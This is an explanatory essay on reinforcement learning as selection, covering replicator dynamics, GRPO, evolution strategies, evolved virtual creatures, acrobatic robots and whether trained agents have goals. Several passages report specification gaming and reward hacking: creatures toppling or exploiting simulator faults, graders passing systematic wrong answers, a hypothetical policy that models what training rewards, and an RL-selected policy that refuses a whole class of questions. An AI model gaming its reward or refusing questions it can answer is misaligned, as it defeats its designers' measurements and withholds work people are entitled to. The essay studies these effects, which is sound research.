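Shuffling more than doubles its share by the fifth round and then loses most of it, although its reward never changes. Its share grows while the average reward is low and shrinks once striding has pushed the average up, because growth in this equation depends on how a behaviour's reward compares with those of the alternatives in use at the time.

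A fourth gait, hopping, might earn a reward of 5. If its starting share is zero, it stays at zero, since zero times $e^5$ is zero. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a gait with a share of one in a billion will probably not occur in a million episodes, so training is very unlikely to reinforce it.

In another family of equations for changing shares, an unused strategy gains a share whenever its payoff would beat the average. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) builds learning rules on these equations, though the learner would still need some way of knowing that payoff. A more common remedy is to deliberately keep some randomness in the policy. Garrido-Merchán describes a learning rule whose limit is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes all the shares towards equality, and compares that term to mutation.

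### Rare behaviours grow slowly

Most reinforcement learning uses ordinary gradients, for which the replicator equation is only an approximation. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls it an "idealized simplification" of what standard policy gradient updates do. With the factor $w_i$ left in, the shares follow

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\left(w_i(r_i - \bar R) - \sum_j w_j^2 (r_j - \bar R)\right)$$

The difference is large when the best behaviour is rare. In the example, striding earns twice as much as shuffling, but the walker shuffles nine times as often, so the ordinary gradient in the first round raises the logit of shuffling by 0.024 and that of striding by only 0.008. After ten rounds with the same step size, the walker still stands in 82 per cent of episodes, shuffles in 16 per cent and strides in 1.5 per cent.

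Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed how this can hurt a learner when circumstances change. A learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins if the choices match. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. By then the learner has almost given up tails, so the logit for tails recovers slowly. Adding a third option that always loses made the slowdown much worse. A learner that followed the replicator equation adapted quickly with or without the third option. For neural networks, Hennes and colleagues proposed a one-line change to the policy gradient that skips the step through the softmax and so removes the extra factor.

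### Selection among a language model's answers

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It normalises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, then raises the probability of answers with positive normalised scores and lowers that of the others. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as selection among a few recurring ways of solving a problem. If GRPO includes a penalty for moving far from the current policy, the analysis gives the multiply-and-rescale rule of the worked example, with the normalised score in place of the reward. Without the penalty, GRPO has an extra factor that slows changes in the probability of rare answers, as the ordinary gradient does.

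In the analysis, finite groups also have an effect like genetic drift, the random change in the make-up of a small population. A solution method with a share of 1 per cent appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers, so its early success depends heavily on chance. When several methods are all correct, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the rest, so a model can become less varied while it becomes more accurate.

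Rad and colleagues focused on graders that make mistakes. They define $J$ as the fraction of correct answers that the grader passes minus the fraction of wrong answers that it passes. A grader that passes 70 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5. Their equations predict that wrong answers die out whenever $J$ is positive, though at 0.5 this takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. They tested this by training a small language model on Python tasks with errors deliberately added to the scores. Accuracy on separate problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The equations treat the grader's errors as random, so they don't cover a grader that reliably passes one kind of wrong answer. Fitness here is the reward the grader gives, so that kind of answer would have high fitness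 and would spread like any other successful behaviour.

### Alice and Bob

Selection acts on what a policy does in training, but a policy also has ways of behaving in situations that training leaves out. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out what can happen as a result. They consider a language model that behaves like a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

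$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. Each policy may behave quite differently on different kinds of prompt, but $r_i$ is its average reward over the training prompts alone.

Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits has two proven effects. The first, concentration, is that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one on the training prompts shrinks towards zero. The second, amplification, is that among policies that tie for best, those that are already more common gain an advantage. If one starts with more weight than another, the ratio between their weights keeps growing, whereas under the replicator equation it would stay constant because the two are equally fit. The proof does not establish whether the rarer policy disappears entirely.

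The experiment used a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions, identical except for a label at the top that read "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Barzdukas and colleagues first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Each begins by giving a name, which shows which one is active. After 1,500 example transcripts, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

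They then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on the same questions with a B label fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on B questions instead selected Bob, with the results reversed.

The model still had the knowledge it needed for the B questions, because it was using that knowledge on the A questions. Training never rewarded refusals, but they spread because the same policy also produced the correct answers, much as a heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping sound. In Larry Wright's sense of "function", answering A questions is a function of the Alice policy, but refusing B questions is not.

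The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, whose accuracy rose from 46 to 92 per cent on the trained label and fell from 44 per cent to zero on the other. It also appeared without labels, when one set of questions was about science and the other tested reading comprehension. In another variant, the two policies had no names, and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The policy that reasoned in Chinese answered B questions and refused A questions. After training on B questions, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95 per cent of A questions, up from 40 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 55 to 11 per cent.

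A version with years in place of letters used a mixture of three policies. Each answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused any with a later date. Training on 2025 questions made the second policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the third dominant, at 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the policies answered them, so there was no variant for selection to favour.

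Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately installed all of these policies, and they describe the results as an existence proof. Their experiments are good evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model that already contains such a mixture, but they weren't designed to show how often pretraining produces sharply divided policies of this kind.

### Where the match with evolution fails

In biology, a share of 1 per cent means that one animal in a hundred is of that type. Most reinforcement learning trains a single network, so a behaviour's share is its probability within that network, and behaviours don't reproduce or die. A behaviour can therefore become very rare without being lost, because the weights that produce it may still be there. The policy that answered questions up to 2026 appeared in only 5 per cent of the transcripts used to set up the mixture, but after two rounds of training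 it was almost the only one left.

Evolution also selects among whole lives, whereas a policy gradient can give credit to single actions, which matters for behaviour with many steps. Suppose a stride needs 50 suitable torques in a row, and the untrained walker produces each with a probability of one half. A complete stride then happens about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so a program that rewarded only complete strides would practically never have one to reward. But if each suitable torque tips the body forward a little and earns some reward, training can raise the 50 probabilities separately. At 0.9 each, a complete stride happens once in about 200 attempts, and at 0.99 it happens more often than not. The rule that a share of zero stays at zero therefore applies to a fixed list of whole behaviours, but a learner can assemble a new behaviour from parts it already produces. Natural selection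 also builds complicated organs by accumulation, but over generations.

Language models often lose this advantage. Rad and colleagues point out that when the only reward comes at the end, training in effect treats the entire answer as a single action. Every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including any that made the answer worse.

Learning also differs from evolution in how changes arise. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. The walker's trial movements are similarly random, but the resulting changes to its network are not. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would have made a successful action more or less probable, then adjusts all the weights to make that action more probable. One trial can therefore produce millions or billions of coordinated changes. An organism's reproductive success gives no comparable information about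 which of its genes to alter.

The derivation above gave each gait its own logit, so that the program could adjust one gait without touching how the others compared. In a neural network, the same weights take part in many behaviours and many situations. Suppose that action $a$ in situation $s$ did better than expected by an amount $A$. A small policy gradient step of size $\alpha$ then changes the log-probability of some other action $b$ in another situation $s'$ by approximately

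$$\alpha A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(b \mid s') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The product is positive if the two actions depend on the same weights in the same direction, negative if they pull those weights in opposite directions, and zero if they have nothing in common. This is why practice on one hurdle can help with another. It is also why rewarding Alice's answers to A questions made Alice more likely to turn up for B questions. Genes have similar side effects, since one gene often influences several traits, so in this respect training differs from evolution only in degree.

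### Evolution strategies

Engineers can also train a network by changing its weights at random and scoring the result. The method is called evolution strategies. In its original form, from the 1960s, a parent solution had one altered offspring and the better of the two survived. Modern versions make $N$ copies of the network, add different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of each copy, and score how well every copy does. The new parent is the old one plus a weighted average of the noise:

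$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\frac{Z_1\epsilon_1 + Z_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

$Z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which copy $i$ scored above or below the group's average. The method works without information about which actions were good and without computing a gradient through the network.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contrasts evolution with reinforcement learning by saying that evolution evaluates "patterns of life" and not isolated movements. This suited its aim of training models to judge correctly whether they know an answer, because the score had to depend on how a model's answer fitted with its separate statement about whether it knew the answer.

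Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that 30 randomly changed copies per round were enough to train models with billions of weights, although researchers had long assumed that random changes at that scale would almost never help. Their main test was a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for instance 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with three billion weights solved 10 per cent of the puzzles before training, 32.5 per cent after the best of the reinforcement learning runs and 60.5 per cent after evolution strategies. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models, though by only about two percentage points on the weakest Llama model. These results come from one kind of puzzle, with a reward only at the end, where gradient methods have the most trouble assigning credit. Still, they are evidence against the idea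 that learning on this scale requires directed changes.

Selection can improve a model even when every copy is worse than its parent. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and compared each round's 30 copies with their parent. This was the case for much of the training, yet the parent kept improving. Their explanation is that random changes in a space with billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length and do a similar amount of damage. The copies that are damaged slightly less show which directions are good. Averaging over the $N$ copies keeps the part of the noise that points in a good direction and shrinks the rest by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The update is also much smaller than the changes made to the copies, so it avoids most of the damage.

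Dailey and colleagues also tried a version closer to survival of the fittest, in which the parent took a small step towards the single best copy and ignored the other 29. The model improved, but considerably less. In the version that worked best, none of the copies survives, and the failures contribute as much information as the successes. The model can therefore improve even when every copy is worse than its parent, whereas an animal population would decline if every offspring were less fit than its parents.

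Hybrid methods make it even harder to separate evolution from reinforcement learning. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes one that randomly alters copies of a model to get varied answers, then uses the scores of those answers for an update much like GRPO's. Deciding whether a training method counts as evolutionary therefore requires looking at each of its features.

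### What the equation leaves open

The replicator equation accounts for the spread of successful behaviour using only a set of behaviours, their shares and their rewards, without assuming that anything in the network wants to succeed. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, argues that biologists and social scientists use this equation to represent different mechanisms, because each group must idealise differently to make it fit. Similarly, in machine learning, the equation would be the same whatever went on inside the network to produce each behaviour.

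For example, one policy might stride by reflex, another might predict where each foot will land, and a third might work out what the training program rewards and do that. If all three earned the same reward on the training course, the replicator equation would leave their relative shares unchanged, and the ordinary gradient would favour whichever started out most common. Training can select for planning only if planning earns more reward. On a course with unpredictable gaps, a policy that looked ahead might fall slightly less often and earn a reward of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the reflex policy. If the planning policy started with a 1 per cent share and the reflex policy with 99 per cent, their shares would be equal after about 230 rounds of the multiply-and-rescale rule. Half of all episodes would then involve planning, but the average reward would have risen only from 0.98 to 0.99.

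## What learned locomotion and acrobatics show

The walker in those examples chose among ready-made gaits. In most real experiments, researchers supply a body and a measure of success, such as speed, and find out afterwards which movements score well. Some researchers breed populations of bodies, while others train a single network. These methods have produced swimming, hurdling, backflips and a kind of skateboarding, along with many falls. A movement is emergent if neither the reward nor a demonstration specified it. To judge how much of a skill emerged, we therefore need to know everything the designers put in, and the reward is often a small part of that.

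### Evolved creatures that fell over

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, each with its own network of simulated neurons. A genetic description set both the shape of the body and the wiring of the network. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best-scoring fifth survived. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. Random changes made the offspring differ from their parents, and some offspring combined the descriptions of two parents. Selection acted on whole creatures rather than on the probabilities of actions within one network.

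To evolve walking creatures, Sims scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who evolve programs, reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over when the simulation started. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. Sims stopped this by letting every body settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

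Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then switched to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air.

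Specification gaming means scoring well on a measure as written, but in a way its designer did not intend. The best-known case is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's page about his video of the project, mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". A creature can cheat in this sense without knowing a rule and getting round it, despite what the word suggests. A rigid tower can score well in a contest of locomotion by toppling, even with its neurons disconnected. A high score is therefore compatible with having no goal and hardly any behaviour.

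Selection also favoured creatures that moved by exploiting faults in the simulated physics. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of their motion, and these errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the longer steps, their undersides sank into the floor before the program detected the collision, and the force that pushed them back out made them vibrate along the ground. After the researchers repaired each simulator, later generations moved in physically possible ways.

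Once Sims had closed the loopholes, he got water snakes, paddlers with four flippers, inchworms and creatures that hopped. He also bred creatures to follow a light, scoring each on its average speed towards it over several trials with the light in different places. Some followed it reliably, and he could lead them along any path by moving it. Others failed to turn when the light was in certain directions. The reliable ones respond to a change in where the goal is without further evolution, much as a heat-seeking missile does. But reversing the sign of the light-sensor signals makes a follower move away from the light. It goes on steering by the signal, whereas an animal that wanted to reach the light might notice that it was getting further away and correct itself.

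Sometimes selection found a valid solution that the researchers had thought impossible. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have a stock of different gaits so that it could still walk after damage. Their program searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team expected no gait to be possible without a foot touching the ground, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. When a leg broke, the real robot tried gaits from the stock and, in under two minutes, settled on one that still worked. This strong robustness came from a search program that the researchers had written, and no gait by itself could adjust to a broken leg.

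Something similar happened by accident when David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were training a robot arm to reach a target. Evolution took five times as long as before, and they discovered that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks slowly turned the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The evolutionary process had adapted to a new link between actions and outcomes. This fits Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about reinforcement learning that much of a simple system's goal-directedness can lie in the process that made it.

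Which behaviour emerges also depends on how easily the search can find it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected the robots to weave gently towards it, but many spun in loops that drifted towards it. Far more control settings produce spinning than weaving, which needs a delicate balance. Spinning was also more robust to high motor speeds and to differences between individual robots.

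In another experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded simulated organisms for following a trail of food and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected them all to take a step too many. One got a perfect score by counting its steps, and would presumably have stopped too soon on a longer trail. An observer who only saw it stop at the end would naturally assume that it had detected the end.

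Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising. They are good evidence that selection can produce such behaviour, but they don't show how often it does.

### Obstacle courses and a reward for speed

In 2017, researchers usually got a particular movement by writing a reward for it or by recording someone performing it. In their locomotion work that year, Heess and colleagues kept the reward simple and varied the surroundings instead. They used a computer to generate a new obstacle course for every episode. Different courses had hurdles, gaps, platforms hovering above the ground, slalom walls or hilly ground.

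They used three bodies. The planar walker, which can't move sideways, has six motorised joints. The quadruped has eight, and the humanoid has 21. For the walker, the reward at each step was

$$r = 10\,v_x + 0.5\,n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, and $n_z$ runs from 1 for an upright torso to −1 for an upside-down one. $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet, $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the set of torques.

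The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself, to leap gaps, and to crouch under platforms or walk over them. The reward formula has no term that rewards these behaviours specifically, and one term penalises crouching. A walker loses 0.4 points a step when it crouches until its torso is 0.8 metres above its feet, but it gets 10 points a step for moving at one metre per second and none for standing in front of a platform. Crouching therefore raised the return on courses with low platforms and lowered it everywhere else, so the course mattered more than the reward in producing crouching.

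The quadruped also jumped, and it turned left and right to get round walls. On one type of course it learned to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to go round. The humanoid learned slalom courses too, although its reward included a penalty for straying from the middle of the track. At each step it lost 0.05 points for being a metre off centre and gained one point for each metre per second of forward speed.

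Besides the reward formula and the course, the designers gave the walker the height of the ground at 50 points, from two metres behind it to eight metres ahead, so it could detect hurdles before reaching them. They also gave the network one part for the state of the body and another for the terrain, which greatly sped up learning. On some courses the hurdles grew taller along the way, so the walker met easy ones first. An engineer who chooses hurdles that only a jump can clear provides a fair amount of information about jumping, even if the reward has no term for jumping.

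The humanoid was much harder to train. Its many joints allowed many ways of moving forward, and Heess and colleagues call some of the resulting gaits "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Results depended on the learning method, the rule for ending episodes and even the random starting weights. In some cases, one run learned a worse gait than another and stayed with it. In others, two runs did equally well with quite different gaits, so the reward did not determine which gait the humanoid learned. The walker, by contrast, learned the same skills whatever its starting weights.

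Heess and colleagues varied friction and slope for the other two bodies. They also put the humanoid on see-saws and pushed its torso at random, and judged by eye that it coped moderately well. None of the experiments changed the goal. "Forward" meant the same direction throughout, and the policies had no input that could direct them elsewhere.

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) showed how much such results depend on settings that papers often leave out. The study varied the bonus that a two-legged walker got for not falling, whether or not it moved forward. With the usual bonus of one point per timestep, it learned to walk. With no bonus, training tended to end in falling forward, like Sims's towers. With five points, the walker balanced and never took a step.

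They also varied the starting posture, which in standard practice is almost the same in every episode. A walker trained the standard way scored about 2,460 from its usual start. When it started with joint angles drawn from 30 per cent of their full range, it scored 644, while a walker trained on such starts scored 2,359. From anywhere in the full range, the scores were 10 and 585. A simulated half-cheetah, which stays stable even after a fall, lost nothing by training from a single posture. The walker's low scores from unfamiliar postures are evidence only about its skill, not about whether it has a goal, since a person who can't get up from an awkward position may still want to.

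### Teaching a backflip

A walker rewarded for progress along a track has to jump when it reaches a hurdle to keep earning reward. A backflip gets it no further, so training on that reward doesn't encourage one. Sims's creatures somersaulted without being directly rewarded for it, but only because somersaulting raised their average speed. Getting a flip that serves no other purpose requires rewarding the flip itself.

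Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this without writing a formula for it. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict those choices by giving every moment of behaviour a reward. If the predicted rewards in clip 1 add up to $R_1$ and those in clip 2 to $R_2$, the model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

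$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of one point, for example, means a probability of 73 per cent. The computer trained the policy on the predicted reward while the person kept comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about an hour of these comparisons. In other tasks, hired raters took three to five seconds per comparison, or roughly 700 to 1,200 an hour.

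Nobody demonstrated a flip or specified the torques, but a person who knew what a backflip looks like steered the training throughout. The flip itself was therefore specified, and only the way of performing it emerged. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training also kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If the person later wanted a different trick, they would have to make new comparisons and train again.

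Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip by hand. But *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written reward as a baseline for a method that learns from one video and 350 human judgements. The two produced the same number of backflips in eight seconds, one more than learning from preferences, although the policy trained on the hand-written reward scored higher on that reward. These differences are small, but they suggest that a reward for flipping was possible to write but difficult to write well.

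Recorded motion gives much more detailed guidance. DeepMimic (Peng et al., 2018) rewards a simulated body at each moment according to how closely it matches a recorded performance, and can reproduce complex movements such as flips. Some episodes can start partway through the recording, which makes exploration easier because the policy can practise landing before it has learned to take off. The recording supplies the sequence of postures, and the policy learns the forces and balance needed to carry it out under simulated physics.

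### A bicycle robot that jumps and flips

Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, used several kinds of guidance on the same robot, which makes them easier to compare. The 23.5-kilogram robot has two wheels, one behind the other, and a heavy head on a movable neck that it can move rapidly to jump. The team trained its policies in simulation and tested them on the real robot.

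The training methods differ in reward density, which here means how much the reward specifies about the movement at every step. For following waypoints, the command is just two numbers that give a target's position on the ground. Reaching a pose uses a final position and orientation, guided tracking uses a rough line and a few orientations, and motion imitation uses a complete sequence of body positions and joint angles. The less the reward specified, the more random variation the policy needed in training. Waypoint policies also needed 30,000 rounds of training, compared with 15,000 for imitation.

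The jumps came from the waypoint reward. It gave up to 6 points a step for being close to the target, falling to 0.8 at a distance of two metres. It also gave up to 1.5 for moving in the right direction and 10 for not having crashed, with small penalties for such things as excessive torque and speed. It gave nothing for leaving the ground. In training, the robot started inside a ring with the target outside, so it had to get over the ring. The ring began flat and rose each time the robot succeeded. Training failed when the ring had a fixed height and when boxes replaced the rings, the latter presumably because a robot can drive round a box.

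Two details of the jump were also unplanned. The robot rides close to a table before pitching upwards, then follows the edge in a snake-like movement instead of leaping from a distance. Fahmi and colleagues think that this saves energy and softens the impact, both of which the reward favoured. The robot also lifts its front wheel slightly before coming down from the table. This behaviour appeared consistently when they added errors to the map of the ground, and they suggest that it protects the robot if the edge is not quite where the map shows it.

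The robot learned to get up from lying upside down in a similar way. The reward for this kip-up depended mainly on the robot ending upright, with its wheels on the ground and its head off the ground. The robot learned to thrust its wheels about a metre into the air, pull them in and swing them underneath itself. The designers let each command to the head and neck move those joints 15 times as far as in the jump policy, which they believe made explosive movements easier to find.

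The flip policy learned by motion imitation. It observes the state of its own body and a clock that runs from 0 to 1 over the course of the flip, but no target or map of the ground. For sideways jumps, one policy first learned the movements from a waypoint reward, and a second policy then imitated them. A demonstration can therefore come from trial and selection rather than from a human performer.

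A separate hand-written program, rather than any learned policy, selects which policy controls the robot. In the longest routine, the operator presses a button and the robot kips up. After 0.8 seconds the program switches to the jump policy and gives it five waypoints in turn, moving to the next when the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the current one. At the fifth, the program starts the flip once the robot is nearly parallel to the table.

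| Stunt on the real robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Jump onto a table 75 cm or 1 m high | 94% |
| Jump while a person moves the waypoint with a joystick | 83% |
| Two tables in a row, after training on one | 67% |
| Three tables in a row, after training on two | 50% |
| Flip, then drive | 100% |
| Kip-up, drive, lie down again | 100% |
| Kip-up, jump, flip, lie down again | 97% |
| Wheelie and sideways jump, autonomous / steered | 93% / 92% |
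| The same with two tables, autonomous / steered | 67% / 67% |

Fahmi and colleagues give the rates without the number of attempts, so the lower ones may be based on very few. They also write that they ran the stunts several times "without failures", which can be true of only some runs. Still, the difference between one table and several is large and appears for both forward and sideways jumps.

The researchers tested the limits of both skills in simulation. The jump policy, trained on tables up to a metre high, succeeded every time up to that height, began to fail above 1.2 metres and usually failed completely at 1.6 metres. A version of the flip that lands on a table had much less margin for error. It worked every time if the table was within 5 centimetres of its expected position, but when the robot came up 20 centimetres short, it always failed because the front wheel hit the side of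 the table. An imitation policy like the flip's has no map of the ground, so it can't adjust to a table that has moved. The jump policy does have a map, but the researchers drew it up in advance from the known layout, and a motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the robot's position.

### Skateboarding and early termination

Recent acrobatic humanoids mostly rely on recorded movement. According to Fahmi and colleagues, systems from 2025 and 2026 such as ASAP, ZEST and Perceptive Humanoid Parkour combine reinforcement learning with large datasets and examples of motion. HUSKY, a 2026 system, enables a real humanoid robot to ride a skateboard. Its reward is higher for movements that resemble recordings of people pushing off, and its designers added a physical model of how leaning steers the board.

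Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach a simulated humanoid, the Booster K1, to skateboard without using recordings of skateboarding. They trained it to keep one foot on a rolling board and push with the other. The largest reward was for moving the board forward. Other terms rewarded keeping the body upright, moving forward with one foot on the board, and keeping the free foot near the ground.

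Much of the shaping came from rules that end an episode early when the policy breaks them. Because most steps earn a positive reward, a policy that breaks a rule early misses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, as the walker that crashed after 50 steps did. Designers therefore don't have to choose the size of a separate penalty. If the average step earned a negative reward, training would instead favour policies that broke the rule quickly.

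The K1's episodes ended if the foot on the board moved more than 5 centimetres from its starting position, if both feet were on the board, or if the body twisted too far out of line with the board. They also ended if the trunk sank too low, which ruled out crawling, or if the robot and the board drifted apart. Each rule blocked an easier way of earning reward. Early in training, most failures came from a misplaced foot. Later, more episodes ended because the board had reached the edge of the permitted area. The rules acted as a curriculum, though nobody changed the task during training.

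All three training runs produced recognisable skateboarding. The robot had one foot on the board and the other near the ground about 98 per cent of the time, and the board moved at an average of 0.27 metres per second, ranging from 0.19 to 0.36 across the runs. The slowest run had the highest total reward, probably because faster boards reached the edge sooner, which ended the episode.

The robot shuffled, barely lifting its pushing foot, rather than striding like a human skater. Soenessardien and colleagues point out that their reward encouraged this, since lifting the foot 10 centimetres cut the near-ground term from 4 points to about 3.1. They did not train a version without that term, so they can't say how much of the shuffle it explains. They also did not remove the termination rules one at a time.

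The phrase "without demonstrations" also slightly understates the help the policy was given. Training began from a policy that could already walk, and every episode began with one foot in place on the board. The starting pose, the bonus for that stance and the termination rules together specified much of what counts as skateboarding. The pushing cycle that moves the board emerged during training. Its robustness is hard to judge because, although the designers varied the friction, the board's mass and the strength of the joint controllers during training, the experiment stayed in simulation on flat ground. The board was a transport roller with swivelling wheels, which doesn't steer when the rider leans.

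The main reward term used only the direction of the target, which was always straight ahead. The policy also received a target speed, which looks like a goal that someone could change, but raising it did not increase the incentive from that term to go faster.

| Case | What earned reward | What else the designers supplied | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved walkers | Average speed | Jointed blocks, then a settling period | Toppling and somersaults, later crawling and hopping |
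| Evolved light followers | Speed towards a light | Light sensors, varied light positions | Steering |
| Planar walker | Mainly forward speed | View of the terrain, obstacle courses, easier hurdles first | Jumping and crouching |
| Obstacle-course humanoid | Mainly forward speed | As above, plus rules for ending episodes | Several gaits, some of them odd |
| Backflip from comparisons | Predicted human approval | About an hour of judgements | The way of performing the flip |
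| Bicycle robot's jump | Closeness to a waypoint | Map of the ground, rising ring | Jumping, snake-like climbing |
| Bicycle robot's kip-up | Standing on its wheels | Larger head and neck movements | The thrust and swing |
| Bicycle robot's flip | Matching a reference motion | The reference, a clock, a program that starts it | Forces and balance |
| Skateboarding humanoid | Mainly forward movement of the board | Walking policy, starting pose, termination rules | A shuffling push |

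### Adapting the means to a fixed end

One reading of these cases is that the skills emerged but the goals came from outside. The goals clearly did come from outside, since Sims chose speed, Heess and colleagues chose forward progress, and the bicycle robot's operator chooses its waypoints.

But a goal can belong to an agent even if it came from outside. A rat's taste for sucrose came from natural selection, and psychologists still count some of its lever-pressing as goal-directed. Defenders of the trained policies can similarly argue that a walker that jumps a hurdle and crouches under a platform is fitting its means to an end, even if it didn't choose the end. This argument has to be checked case by case, and it fails for the bicycle robot's flip, because that policy follows a clock and would start the same movement with the table in the wrong place.

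The case for goal-directed behaviour is stronger for the walker. Its movements change when the way forward changes, which is half of what such behaviour requires. But it trained on many hurdles, gaps and platforms, so a set of reflexes linking each terrain shape to a movement would look the same on these courses.

The jumping policy is the strongest evidence, because its target can move. In training, the waypoint stayed fixed during each episode. On the real robot, a person moved it continuously with a joystick, and the robot changed course at once and still made 83 per cent of its jumps. The policy therefore responds to a changed goal, at least when the change is in the goal's location. The second table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy's map covers an area only 1.5 metres long, so a reflex that works on the first table could work again on the second.

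A detour would be a more informative test. Suppose a table too high to jump stood between the robot and its waypoint, with open floor on either side. A policy that predicted where its movements would lead could go around the table, even if that meant first turning away from the waypoint, whereas one that had only learned to head for the waypoint and jump whatever was in front of it would ride into the table. When Fahmi and colleagues wanted the robot to park itself from anywhere in the room, they wrote a conventional planning program to choose the route instead of leaving that to the learned policy. The program searches a map for a clear path and passes it to the policy as waypoints or steering commands.

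Unlike the rats that fell ill after eating pellets, the robot receives no input about whether its target is still worth reaching, so the operator has to send a different waypoint or switch to another policy. Its jumping is goal-directed in that it depends on where the target is and what stands in the way, but it does not meet the psychologists' further condition that the animal must want the outcome.

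## Whether trained agents contain goals and plans

To go round a table too high to jump, the bicycle robot would have to reject the direct route without first riding into the table. Dennett built a classification of minds around this ability. Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes its levels in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn during their lives, by trying actions and repeating those that are rewarded. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in an internal model without performing it. *Some different ways to think* adds the last level, Gregorian creatures, which also learn from their culture.

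Dennett called this the Tower of Generate and Test, because each level produces variants and keeps those that pass some test. A Popperian creature generates possible actions and tests them by predicting their outcomes, so planning is a process of trial and selection that happens inside the agent.

During training, the walker learns like a Skinnerian creature, since it has to fall before falling becomes less likely. But the resulting network might still be Popperian, if training happened to favour weights that predict and compare outcomes. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes to turn an observation into an action. They are unlikely to find a sharp boundary between the two types. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) wrote that some creatures lie between them, and that real creatures of either type lack the understanding that caricatures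 attribute to them.

### Box-pushing puzzles

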